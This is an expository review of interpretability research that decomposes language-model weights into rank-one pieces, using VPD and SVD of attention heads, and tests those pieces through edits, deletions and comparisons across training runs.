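U′ has a minus sign because this piece has negative readings on emoticons. Suppose its reading is −10 on the colon of an emoticon and −0.1 on a colon that introduces a list. With α = 3, the edited piece adds 30 units along the "o" direction at the emoticon's colon and only 0.3 at the list's colon.

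The edit therefore depends on the piece having small readings wherever it is supposed to be idle. VPD doesn't guarantee this, since it only requires that an idle piece be removable with its old write direction. For example, query piece 308 has large readings on many copula verbs where its importance is 0, so rewriting it would disturb all those positions.

The edit is good evidence about what piece 2359 reads, but weaker evidence about what it originally wrote, because the edit discards the old write direction. The edit also doesn't show whether deleting the piece would stop the model from producing emoticons, since five similar pieces would remain.

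Bushnaq and colleagues used two measures of side effects, both based on the KL divergence between the edited and original models. The first covers the 20 tokens on either side of each position where the piece is important, and the second covers positions across the whole dataset where it is not. For comparison, they trained standard low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the same matrix. The training rewarded "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to the surrounding 20 tokens.

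At the same success rate, adapters trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but more across the dataset. Adapters trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit both near emoticons and across the dataset. Goodfire acknowledges this gap in its summary but stresses that the hand edit needed no training and was the first technique the researchers tried. One layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, so a write direction that avoids disturbing that layer might have fewer side effects.

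The researchers' scoring limits what the edit can show. They counted successes only at positions where piece 2359 was in use, so an emoticon handled entirely by the other five pieces would not count as a failure. If the piece were in use on an ordinary colon, turning that colon into ":o" would count as a success. The researchers also call the example cherry-picked, because they chose emoticons after noticing that the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

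### Decomposing only what some inputs need

The targeted method that Vigouroux and Sharkey tried on toy networks was designed partly for edits like these. It trains on two streams of text, the target text that the researcher wants to explain and ordinary text. On the target text, an adversary may remove any part of the leftover matrix Δ, so the rank-one pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength and can contribute as much to the output as necessary.

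The importance penalty applies to both streams but not to Δ. Anything the target doesn't need therefore ends up in Δ, and the penalty pushes the rank-one pieces to interfere with ordinary text as little as possible.

Without the ordinary text, a narrow set of target prompts would leave the pieces partly arbitrary. Suppose the input to a matrix is always a multiple of (1, 0) on the target prompts. A piece that reads along (1, 0) and a piece that reads along (1, 5) have the same reading on every target prompt. But on an ordinary input of (0, 1), the first has a reading of 0 and the second a reading of 5, so deleting the second would damage unrelated text.

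When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a decomposition of a language model on only two prompts, it reproduced the model's outputs on those prompts, but deleting its pieces had heavy side effects on other prompts. Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small, also based on just two sentences, has the same weakness in principle, although their edits did little damage elsewhere.

#### Pieces for style sheets

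The first large target was CSS, the language that styles web pages. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted 1,638 pieces from the same four-layer model, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. With only these pieces, the model stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. The divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tested, and in English the model tended to predict "the" over and over.

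Deleting all 1,638 pieces would have damaged other text too, because many of them are also in use outside CSS. The researchers therefore made a shortlist of pieces that are often in use on CSS and rarely elsewhere, then deleted individual pieces from it. They show three examples:

| Location of the piece | Apparent role in CSS |
|---|---|
| First layer's MLP | Predicting a hyphen after a keyword |
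| Last layer's MLP | Predicting a unit such as "px" or "%" after a number |
| Last layer's MLP | Handling indentation |

Each deletion made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left its predictions on other languages essentially unchanged. The indentation piece is not active on Python indentation, even though the spaces look the same. The hyphen piece is active in some HTML and Python files, but only where they contain CSS snippets.

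These are among the best separability results for single pieces. But the shortlist contained only pieces that are rarely in use outside CSS, so any side effects there were already likely to be small. Three examples are also too few to estimate how many of the 1,638 pieces are this specific.

Another difficulty is duplication. Deleting some of the CSS pieces caused clear damage when only the extracted pieces were running, but almost none in the full model. Vigouroux and Sharkey take this as preliminary evidence that Δ contains duplicates of some mechanisms, as in their toy copying network.

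#### Swapping "np" and "pd"

Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. Their targets were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd" when loading these libraries. The decomposition produced 248 subcomponents, which Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted one at a time.

Some deletions affected only "np", some only "pd" and some both. A few of the shared pieces, such as those active at the start of every line, also mattered on ordinary text. Deleting the pieces specific to "np" and "pd" stopped the model from producing either completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. This shows that the pieces can be removed as a set, but not that either association depends on a single piece.

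They then tried to make the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". They took two pieces of the same matrix, one specific to each prompt, and swapped their write directions but kept their read directions. They also rescaled the write directions to allow for differences in the readings. Suppose the numpy piece has a reading of 4 on its prompt and the pandas piece has a reading of 2 on its own. With the unscaled pandas write direction, the numpy piece would write twice as much as the pandas piece used to, so the direction has to be halved.

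The swap worked, including when the import lines appeared in natural code. On most other text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, even at positions where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a single piece can have a function of its own. The description "reads numpy, writes np" predicts the outcome, and nothing in the training rewarded pieces for surviving an exchange of write directions. But the researchers tried the swap on only two pairs, one in a value matrix and one in an MLP down matrix of the same layer, and they chose both in advance because the pairs looked promising. They also warn that short memorised sequences are easy to edit, and that editing a model's knowledge of the world will probably be harder.

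The narrow target also affects what counts as one piece. If two pieces of a matrix always write 3U₁ and 2U₂ on the target, a single piece that writes 3U₁ + 2U₂ can replace them both. Vigouroux and Sharkey see signs of this merging in the four-layer model. Their targeted decomposition of the two import prompts uses 77 pieces, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same prompts. A single piece from a targeted decomposition may therefore combine many pieces from a full one, so a successful edit to a targeted piece doesn't imply that an edit to a piece from the full decomposition would succeed.

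### Changing one number to remove German

A 2026 hackathon experiment used the full decomposition of the four-layer model for an even more restricted edit. The researcher kept every read and write direction fixed and trained only the strength of chosen pieces, replacing UVᵀ with mUVᵀ, where m starts at 1. Setting m to 0 deletes the piece, and a negative m reverses what the piece writes.

The researcher wanted to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. He or she first adjusted 16 pieces at once, but most of their labels were about foreign languages in general. Only 3.attn.v:513, a value piece in the last layer, had a label specific to German. Adjusting just that piece worked better than adjusting all 16 when little German training text was available. With about four tokens of German, it raised the loss on German to 10.83, which is chance level, and the loss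 on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens of German to achieve the same.

The effect on other languages was found by accident, because the researcher had asked for a penalty on damage to English but forgot to protect anything else. The adapters often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well, while the better of the single-subcomponent edits left French and Spanish almost untouched. An adapter confined to the matrix containing that subcomponent still heavily damaged all three languages, so knowing which matrix to edit was not enough to avoid the damage.

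The single-piece edit damaged Italian, and the piece's examples indicated that it isn't purely German. The label was incomplete, and nothing in it suggested Italian, which is a good reason to test labels by changing the pieces.

Training ruined the model's German either by reversing the sign of the piece or by making the piece enormously larger. Reversal had fewer side effects. Neither solution deletes the piece, which would mean setting m to 0. Since m passes through 0 on its way from 1 to a negative value, deletion was presumably not enough to bring German down to chance. A reversed piece pushes predictions the wrong way whenever German text activates it, so it can overwhelm other pieces that still process German correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the piece detects German than that it stores the model's knowledge of German.

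Two of the headline numbers are also less impressive than they look. The count of four tokens excludes all the German text used for the decomposition and the labels, which the researcher acknowledged was "cheating" in a sense. The limit of 0.1 on the damage to English is fairly loose for this model, because in the earlier reconstruction tests a rise of 0.13 was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the model's training compute.

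A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done just as well, since it would also have learned from plenty of German text. The researcher replied that a fair comparison would be hard because an autoencoder's directions describe activations and are not parts of the weights. Adding a fixed vector to the activations would affect every text, not only German. The objection still stands, because the experiment compared editing the single subcomponent only with other ways of changing the weights.

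### When one piece is enough

The emoticon and German edits each changed only one piece, even though other pieces have related functions. Both edits made the piece write something new or reversed, and a strong enough signal of this kind can overpower whatever the other pieces write. This kind of edit only requires a piece that reliably detects the right inputs.

For deletion to work, the piece must also supply something that no other piece supplies. On the bracket prompt, two pieces each had a large effect, but the prediction nearly disappeared only when both were deleted. For the "Kobe Bryant" sentence in GPT-2 small, the largest effect required suppressing two directions, one for each name. In attention, the natural unit to delete is often a pair. Cao and colleagues studied the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary".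 Deleting one query piece and one key piece from a head that helps the model avoid repeating "John" substantially reduced the attention that the head uses to do this.

Even a clean edit may not show where a network stores something. Christensen and Smith cite earlier research that concluded a fact can be edited in a place where the network does not store it. They think their own subcomponents for athletes may be where the facts originate, but a successful edit alone does not show this.

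The choice of examples also limits the evidence. The researchers chose emoticons because few pieces seemed to be involved, the CSS pieces because they were rarely used elsewhere, and the German piece because of its label. These successes show that some single pieces are separable, but estimating what share are would require choosing targets at random.

Cao and colleagues came closest to doing so. For one matrix in each of three models, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output and drew 50 of its features at random. For each feature, they ranked the pieces by their estimated effect on it and deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 from the weights. They measured the chosen feature's share of the total change across all features, then divided it by the share from deleting the same number of random pieces, so a score of 1 means the ranking did no better than chance.

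| Source of the pieces | GPT-2 small | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Cao and colleagues' own method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Their transcoder-based method | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

VPD's pieces did no better than random ones in any of the three models. For the two larger models, this could mean that VPD failed to find meaningful pieces, since the pieces also scored near chance on intruder detection. That explanation fits GPT-2 small less well, because VPD's pieces there scored 0.53 on intruder detection, well above chance, when only uses with an importance above 0.1 counted. Fairly readable pieces can apparently still be poor targets for deletion.

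The test has weaknesses. It comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and it uses autoencoder features as the standard, while VPD aims to preserve the model's final predictions. A VPD piece could have a clean effect on those predictions and still change many features. The scores also average over deletions of 1 to 50 pieces, so they don't show how well a single deletion works. The gap is also smaller in absolute terms. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.3% of the change fell on the chosen feature with Cao and colleagues' method, compared with 2.0% for VPD.

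VPD's removal losses, which train pieces to be removable in any combination, seem to make deletions more precise. A version of VPD that also learns to reproduce the matrix's own output scored 1.1 on the 8-billion-parameter model, and its score fell to 0.4 without the removal losses. However, the score of 1.1 was still only about as good as chance.

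## Whether the same subcomponents reappear across training runs

A successful edit shows that a piece can be changed separately, but another decomposition of the same network might contain different pieces that are just as easy to edit. Researchers can look for one by repeating the decomposition's training from different random starting values. If the second run reproduces the network as well as the first, with as few pieces per input, but returns different pieces, then neither set is the only good answer. A group of pieces from one run may still span the same space as a group from the other, since mixing the pieces within a group leaves that space unchanged.

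Repetition across runs is an imperfect test of whether the network uses a subcomponent. A method such as the SVD can return the same pieces every time without matching anything the network uses. Two runs can also produce different subcomponents because one stopped before it reached a good solution.

### Two runs of the full decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD decompositions of their language model run with different seeds. As on the toy networks, they measured agreement by mean maximum cosine similarity, which here averages the similarity between each subcomponent in one run and its closest match in the other. They did the same for transcoders.

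| What they compared | Similarity between runs | Similarity for untrained pieces |
|---|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| VPD read directions | 0.516 | 0.130 |
| VPD whole rank-one pieces | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| Per-layer transcoders, aiming at the final output | 0.439 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, aiming at the final output | 0.347 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, aiming at each MLP's output | 0.806 | |
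| Cross-layer transcoders, aiming at each MLP's output | 0.608 | |

The untrained figures are above zero because the best match among many random directions is always slightly similar. VPD's scores are well above them, so the runs do find related structure. But two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, which is far from a match. The score for whole pieces is lower still because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is a product:

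cos(U₁V₁ᵀ, U₂V₂ᵀ) = cos(U₁, U₂) × cos(V₁, V₂)

Two pieces whose read and write directions each have a similarity of 0.5 therefore score only 0.25 as matrices.

Many pieces must match partly across runs, or share one direction with a piece that differs in the other. If some pieces recurred exactly and the rest matched only at the untrained level, the average of 0.283 for whole pieces would require about 27% exact matches. The write directions would then average about 0.37, but they average 0.48.

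Mixing within groups could produce partial matches like these, but only if the groups are fairly large. If two runs each split the 2 × 2 identity matrix into perpendicular pieces at random angles, their best-matching pieces would have an average similarity of about 0.82. For an identity matrix of rank 20, the average would be about 0.24 for the pieces and about 0.49 for the single directions. The rank-20 values are close to the measured ones, though other causes could produce the same averages.

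The training objective seems to matter more for consistency across runs than whether the units are parts of the weights. Per-layer transcoders score 0.81 when they learn to match each MLP's output, but only 0.44 when they learn to match the final output, as VPD does. Different internal activations can lead to the same prediction, so matching the final output constrains the units less. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want VPD to reproduce internal activations perfectly, because it would then also reproduce noise from superposition that has no effect on the predictions. Cao and colleagues argue that internal activations can narrow down the choice between decompositions. If they are right, also training VPD to match internal activations should make its runs more similar, though some components might then describe noise.

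Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these similarities matter. They think there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set, and they care more about faithfulness than consistency. That priority is reasonable for someone who wants to edit the model, since any faithful decomposition would do. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for claims that the model has a mechanism for a particular task, because a second run might divide the same computation differently.

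Vigouroux and Sharkey give five reasons why two decompositions may differ, and not all of them are faults. Each should leave a different sign:

| Reason for the difference | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| The pieces are parts of one higher-rank mechanism | Their sum recurs, although the pieces do not |
| Query and key pieces have rotated together | Their attention scores recur, although their write directions do not |
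| Training has not fully converged | Longer training brings the runs closer together |
| The pieces compute the right output in a way the network does not | Worst-case removal of unneeded pieces changes the output |
| Narrow data has merged several pieces into one | Broader data separates them |

### Closer agreement on two prompts

Vigouroux and Sharkey found much closer agreement with targeted decomposition, which extracts only the pieces that chosen inputs need. They ran it twice on the same four-layer model, with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as the target. They matched pieces by the similarity of the whole rank-one matrices, then compared the directions within each matched pair. The read directions were very similar. The write directions also agreed well, though slightly less so in the query and key matrices.

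A decomposition can rotate queries and keys together without changing the attention scores. For example, a query of (1, 0) and a key of (2, 0) give a score of 2, and so do (0, 1) and (0, 2). Worst-case removal should limit this because it mixes original and decomposed weights, which pairs a rotated query with an unrotated key and can change the score. Vigouroux and Sharkey still consistently see the weaker agreement across runs and suspect that some rotation remains.

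The small target probably makes it easier for two runs to agree. Both prompts are three tokens long and begin with "import", so each matrix receives only five different input vectors from the target text. The joint decomposition has 77 pieces, or about three per matrix, while a decomposition of the whole model has thousands.

Vigouroux and Sharkey also checked whether decompositions of nested targets are consistent. If the pieces correspond to real mechanisms, decomposing both prompts together should give roughly the pieces for "numpy" plus those for "pandas". Of the 77 joint pieces, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt decomposition. Eighteen matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, and 32 matched both.

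Higher-rank mechanisms should cause some mismatches, since a narrow target reveals only part of them, as in the toy network. Suppose both prompts pass through a 2 × 2 identity matrix, where numpy produces the input (1, 0) and pandas produces (1, 1). Decomposing the matrix for numpy alone would probably yield a piece that reads and writes along (1, 0). When the target includes both prompts, the slanted split uses the fewest pieces per prompt. Its numpy piece still writes along (1, 0) but reads along (1, −1), so its output for pandas is zero. The two numpy pieces have a similarity of only 0.71, even though the network and its output for numpy are the same in both cases.

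The nested test therefore gives good evidence that the method is consistent on small targets. It gives weaker evidence about the pieces of the full decomposition, because a piece that recurs in every targeted run may still merge several of those pieces.

### A stable number of pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of the main decomposition, from about 19,000 to 156,000 pieces. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction changed little. For transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. They report the same contrast in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and the one trained on SimpleStories.

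These counts are not comparable with the 9,972 pieces of the main decomposition. In the main decomposition, a piece counted as in use if its average importance was above one in a million, while in the capacity test it had to be active at least once per million tokens. This difference alone doesn't explain the lower count in the capacity test, because any piece that meets the first condition must have nonzero importance more than once per million tokens. Either the capacity test ignored very small importance values, or the runs differed in some other way.

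The flat count is evidence against feature splitting, which VPD's removal losses make difficult. Suppose VPD replaced a 2 × 2 identity matrix with four pieces, each reading and writing along its own direction, at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. For the input (1, 0), the first piece alone gives the correct output, so the other three look unnecessary. But with a mask that keeps all four and removes the leftover matrix Δ, the output is (2, 0), twice what it should be, and transcoder training does not include this test.

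To check whether the transcoders were splitting features rather than discovering new ones, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output directions of small and large versions, counting a similarity above 0.5 as a match. Of the latents in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the pieces in the half-capacity run had more than one match in the run with four times the capacity. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD pieces have little similarity across runs anyway, and a piece with no match also counts as one that has not split.

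VPD might find about 7,000 subcomponents in every run and still divide the network differently each time. For example, SPD's two subcomponents of the identity matrix could lie along any pair of axes. The stable count suggests that the amount of structure VPD finds does not depend on capacity, but it does not show which subcomponents would reappear in every run.

The count may also depend on the penalties, which the capacity test did not vary. In the earlier toy experiments with SPD, a stronger importance penalty produced something like feature splitting. In a post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say this came from a mathematical bug, apparently a function that allowed negative importance values. That removes one piece of evidence that the penalty itself causes splitting, but it doesn't show that the count would stay the same under other penalty settings.

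Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can share a smaller fraction of their features as capacity grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features had a match in a second run when the autoencoder had 512 features, 87.0% when it had 4,096, and 54.5% when it had 32,768, although the largest autoencoder also used twice as many features per input. Repeating the VPD seed comparison at different capacities would show whether its subcomponents also match less often as capacity grows.

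### Stable groups with unstable members

Comparing the spaces that groups span can reverse the verdict of a piece-by-piece comparison. Suppose that run A finds a group of two pieces that read along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and two other runs find different pairs:

| Run | Read directions | Average best match with A | Share inside A's plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.80 | 100% |
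| C | (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | 82% |

Piece by piece, C looks closer to A. But B has found exactly the same plane and merely chosen other axes within it, while one of C's directions leaves the plane. The last column is

share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖²

where the columns of X are the other run's directions, P projects them onto A's plane, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result needs a chance level. In three dimensions, a plane captures two thirds of a random direction on average, so C's 82% is unimpressive. In 768 dimensions it captures only 0.26%.

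Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature at least 0.7 similar to it. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. The space spanned by one run's unstable features captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as its own.

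This evidence is only moderately strong for GPT-2, because the unstable features occupy roughly 60% of the 768 dimensions, and spaces that large overlap a great deal by chance. A cleaner case comes from an artificial dataset with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. But the spaces that different runs learned for those 20 overlapped clearly more than they would by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that mixing within a shared space may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

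Their unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing a set of them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. If the same is true of VPD, an average that counts every subcomponent equally understates how well the runs agree on the ones that matter most. We could not pick those out by checking which subcomponents have readable labels. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared between runs, but many still received labels that predicted their activity well.

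Nobody appears to have compared groups of weight pieces from different runs in this way. A researcher would take a group from one VPD run, find the pieces from another run that the model needs at the same positions, and measure how much of their read and write directions lies in the first group's read and write spaces. The researcher would also have to compare the sum of each group's pieces, because two groups can read and write the same plane but do different things to the points in it, as an identity matrix and a 90-degree rotation do.

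## Singular vectors of attention heads

Runs of VPD differ partly because training starts from random values. The singular value decomposition (SVD) avoids this problem by calculating rank-one pieces directly from the weights, without training. It returns the same pieces every time unless some singular values are equal. Researchers have used it mainly on attention heads, where it can treat two matrices as one.

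### Splitting a whole head

An attention score depends on a head's query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through their product, W_QᵀW_K. The SVD writes this product as

W_QᵀW_K = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same goes for the vectors v. The singular values σ run from largest to smallest. If x is the vector of the current token and y the vector of an earlier one, then, apart from a constant scaling factor,

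score = Σ σₖ (uₖᵀx)(vₖᵀy)

Both vectors of a query–key piece are therefore read directions, one for the current token and one for the earlier token. In VPD, any query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent, which gave 720 pairs per head in one layer of the small language model. In the SVD, each query direction is paired with exactly one key direction, so a head in GPT-2 small, whose queries and keys are 64 numbers long, has only 64 terms. Multiplying the query and key matrices first also removes an ambiguity that affects VPD, because rotating the queries and keys together changes each matrix but not their product.

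The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O also form a product, W_OW_V. Each rank-one component of this product reads one direction from the earlier token and writes one direction into the residual stream at the current position.

These conveniences have a cost. A 64-dimensional head gets at most 64 pieces per product, however many mechanisms it holds in superposition. Each decomposition covers one product in one head, whereas VPD's subcomponents can span several heads. The SVD also uses no text, so it doesn't show which inputs use a piece. A singular value measures how strongly a piece would respond to a suitable input, even if such inputs never occur. In this invented example, the piece with the smaller singular value contributes far more to the score:

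| Singular value | Reading of current token | Reading of earlier token | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

### Reading the vectors as tokens

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of Conjecture, an AI safety company, found a quick way to interpret these pieces. They multiplied the write directions of value–output products in GPT-2 medium by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vectors into predictions, which gave every token a score for each direction. The highest-scoring tokens often shared a theme. One late head had separate vectors for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices produced no themes.

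The method worked less well in some cases. The vector with the largest singular value usually corresponded only to common words, query–key products were much harder to interpret, and some vectors mixed unrelated themes. A 2026 paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, applies the same training-free method to MLP matrices.

The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, as with VPD's subcomponents, but both ends can have a meaning, so a complete label has to describe both. Millidge and Black found a vector with words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. In a value–output piece, the sign of the reading determines which end the head writes. In a query–key piece, readings of 2 and 3 add the same amount to the score as readings of −2 and −3, so one piece can match two unrelated pairs of patterns.

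Deleting the fire vector made "fire" less likely after a prompt that strongly suggested it. But Millidge and Black reported that deleting one vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because processing seemed to be spread across the network.

### One direction for two names, three for a list

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular vectors to find the signals that heads send one another. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John that Cao and colleagues later used. Inhibition heads make a later "mover" head attend less to the repeated name, and the mover head then copies the other name.

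To look for the connection in the weights, they used a composition score:

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here W₁ is the matrix the earlier head writes with, W₂ is the matrix the later head reads with, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads much of what the earlier one writes. For whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful, and heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones. Splitting the earlier head into its singular components made individual components stand out. In one inhibition head, the highest-scoring component was five standard deviations above the average.

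They then tested these pieces by measuring the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Deleting the best-scoring piece from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by only 7–14%, probably because the other inhibition heads send a similar signal. Keeping only the best-scoring piece in each inhibition head preserved nearly half of the difference (0.3 of the original 0.7), while keeping only the piece with the largest singular value in each head preserved just 0.04.

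Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a point along the write direction of its best component. This single direction was enough to control which name position the mover head attended to less, whatever the names were. Points towards one end reduced its attention to the first name, and points towards the other end reduced its attention to the second.

A single component was not enough for longer lists. In another task, the model read a list of 3 to 20 objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. Changing one component could direct the mover head to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. The reason may be geometric. Suppose the signal is a number α that changes the score of the object in position p by αp. With three objects, a positive α favours the third and a negative α favours the first,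 but no value favours the second. With more dimensions, each position can have its own direction.

When the researchers varied three pieces together, they found a separate region of the three-dimensional space for each position. The regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. With three objects, setting the pieces to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. With eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unedited model achieved with four. The researchers had to know the answer's position to do this, so the result shows what the space can control but isn't a practical improvement to the model. The experiment is good evidence that the position signal is made up of several pieces, and that a label for any one of them would be incomplete.

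Other connections also varied in rank. The head that detects repeated tokens sent its signal through two rank-one components. No component stood out in the connection between heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

### Why perpendicular vectors might match features

The SVD makes its singular vectors perpendicular even when the network's features are not, so it is surprising that any singular vectors match features, and more surprising that several in one head do. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when such matches should occur.

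Researchers added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions. They trained the head to attend when one chosen feature was present in the current token and another was present in the earlier token. After training, the query–key product had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. Those features had also become perpendicular to the other 18, which reduces interference when the network reconstructs its inputs.

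They also proved a general result for a head that looks for one pair of features. Let the columns of X be all the features that can occur in the current token, and let x₁ be the one the head looks for. If tokens are random sums of features and the head learns its task perfectly, the query–key product has rank one, and its singular vector for the current token is proportional to

(XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁

If the features are spread evenly in all directions, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points along x₁. Otherwise, it can point in a different direction and still detect x₁ perfectly. For example, if the only features are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives (1, −0.75). This vector is about 37 degrees away from x₁, but it is perpendicular to x₂ and therefore ignores it. An analyst who knows all the features can recover x₁ by multiplying the singular vector by XXᵀ.

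Franco and colleagues proved a limit on the angle between the vector and the feature when features are only slightly uneven. Their measure of unevenness is 0 for perfectly even features, and the proof requires a value below 0.5. If the features of both tokens are equally uneven, the limit is informative only below about 0.11. Using sparse autoencoder features, they estimated values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 small, depending on the layer, so the proof doesn't apply to that model. At a value of 10, the most crowded direction has 11 times the average share of the features.

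Alignment might still occur there, since the limit is a worst case. In a toy network with fixed features and similar unevenness, the average cosine similarity between features and their best-matching singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Chance alone would give about 0.61, the average best match between a random direction in ten dimensions and ten perpendicular vectors. Correcting for the unevenness with XXᵀ improved the match considerably.

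A head may also have to handle more feature pairs than it has dimensions. Franco and colleagues trained a five-dimensional head on up to ten pairs. The pairs with the strongest effect on attention each got their own singular vectors, while the weakest shared the piece with the smallest singular value. The head could then confuse the weak pairs, for example by matching the query feature of one with the key feature of another. This partly answers the objection that overlapping mechanisms cannot all be perpendicular, because the important ones in the toy network became perpendicular and only the rest overlapped. But the toy network had a single head, whereas many heads in a language model read the same residual stream, and features that are perpendicular for one head may have to overlap with features that matter to another.

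### How many pieces a trained head uses

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its singular vectors, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether the two align. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features lie along singular vectors, then a few singular pieces should account for the attention. Because the softmax depends on differences between scores, the researchers split the difference between the attended token's score and the average score of the other tokens into contributions from each piece.

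One test used 12 heads in Pythia-160M, a small language model with published training checkpoints, and a single sentence about who receives a basketball. By the end of training, one to four pieces were typically enough to reach the full difference. In GPT-2 small, the number was also low for most heads across 128 prompts of the same type.

This count can be misleadingly low because it ignores cancellation. Suppose the pieces contribute 6, 3, −3 and −2, for a total of 4. The first piece alone exceeds the total, so the count is one, although all four pieces affect the score. Franco and colleagues also used a measure based on the absolute sizes of the contributions, which avoids this problem. By that measure too, attention became concentrated in fewer pieces during training. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depends on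 the particular directions of the vectors. The largest contributions often came from pieces with some of the smallest singular values.

The test supports alignment but does not prove it. The paper notes that some singular vectors may instead follow directions crowded with features. Some heads also remained much less concentrated than others, possibly because they respond to more features.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how few singular components are enough to perform a task. They split every head and MLP in GPT-2 small into these components and trained a mask between 0 and 1 for each one. The training rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised large mask values. The tasks were choosing the right name, choosing a year later than a given year, and choosing "he" or "she".

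| Task | Pieces masked out | KL divergence | Same answer as original | Accuracy, masked and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% and 77% |

The masked model kept most of its behaviour on names and pronouns. On years it usually gave a different answer from the original model, though many years can be correct. The trained masks did much better than masks that kept random pieces or the pieces with the largest singular values.

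These percentages show how many pieces don't need the specific details that determine the answer. Except in the query–key products, masked pieces still ran, but on activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. They could therefore still supply everything the two prompts had in common, so the percentages don't mean that the model can do without nine tenths of its pieces.

### Several functions in one head

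Ahmad and colleagues then examined a head that earlier research had described simply as a name mover, and found components with different patterns in its query–key product. The first responds strongly to the first token of any text. The seventh separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", for example, it scores "Jerry" at 2.87 and "went" at −4.33. The 28th also picks out names, and often responds more to the first mention of a name than to a later one.

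The piece for first tokens clearly does something different from the other two, so "name mover" is too coarse a label for the head. It is less clear that the other two have separate functions, because both respond to names. Their being perpendicular doesn't show that their functions differ, since the SVD makes all its pieces perpendicular. Similarly, in the year task, several pieces of the same head attend strongly to the same year. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the network's subroutines.

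They tested some directions by replacing the readings of the gender-related value–output pieces with the averages for the opposite gender, which reversed the model's choice of pronoun. However, they changed several pieces together and had to amplify them, in one version by a factor of 20, to get nearly complete reversal. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but it is weaker evidence about how much each piece contributes at its normal strength.

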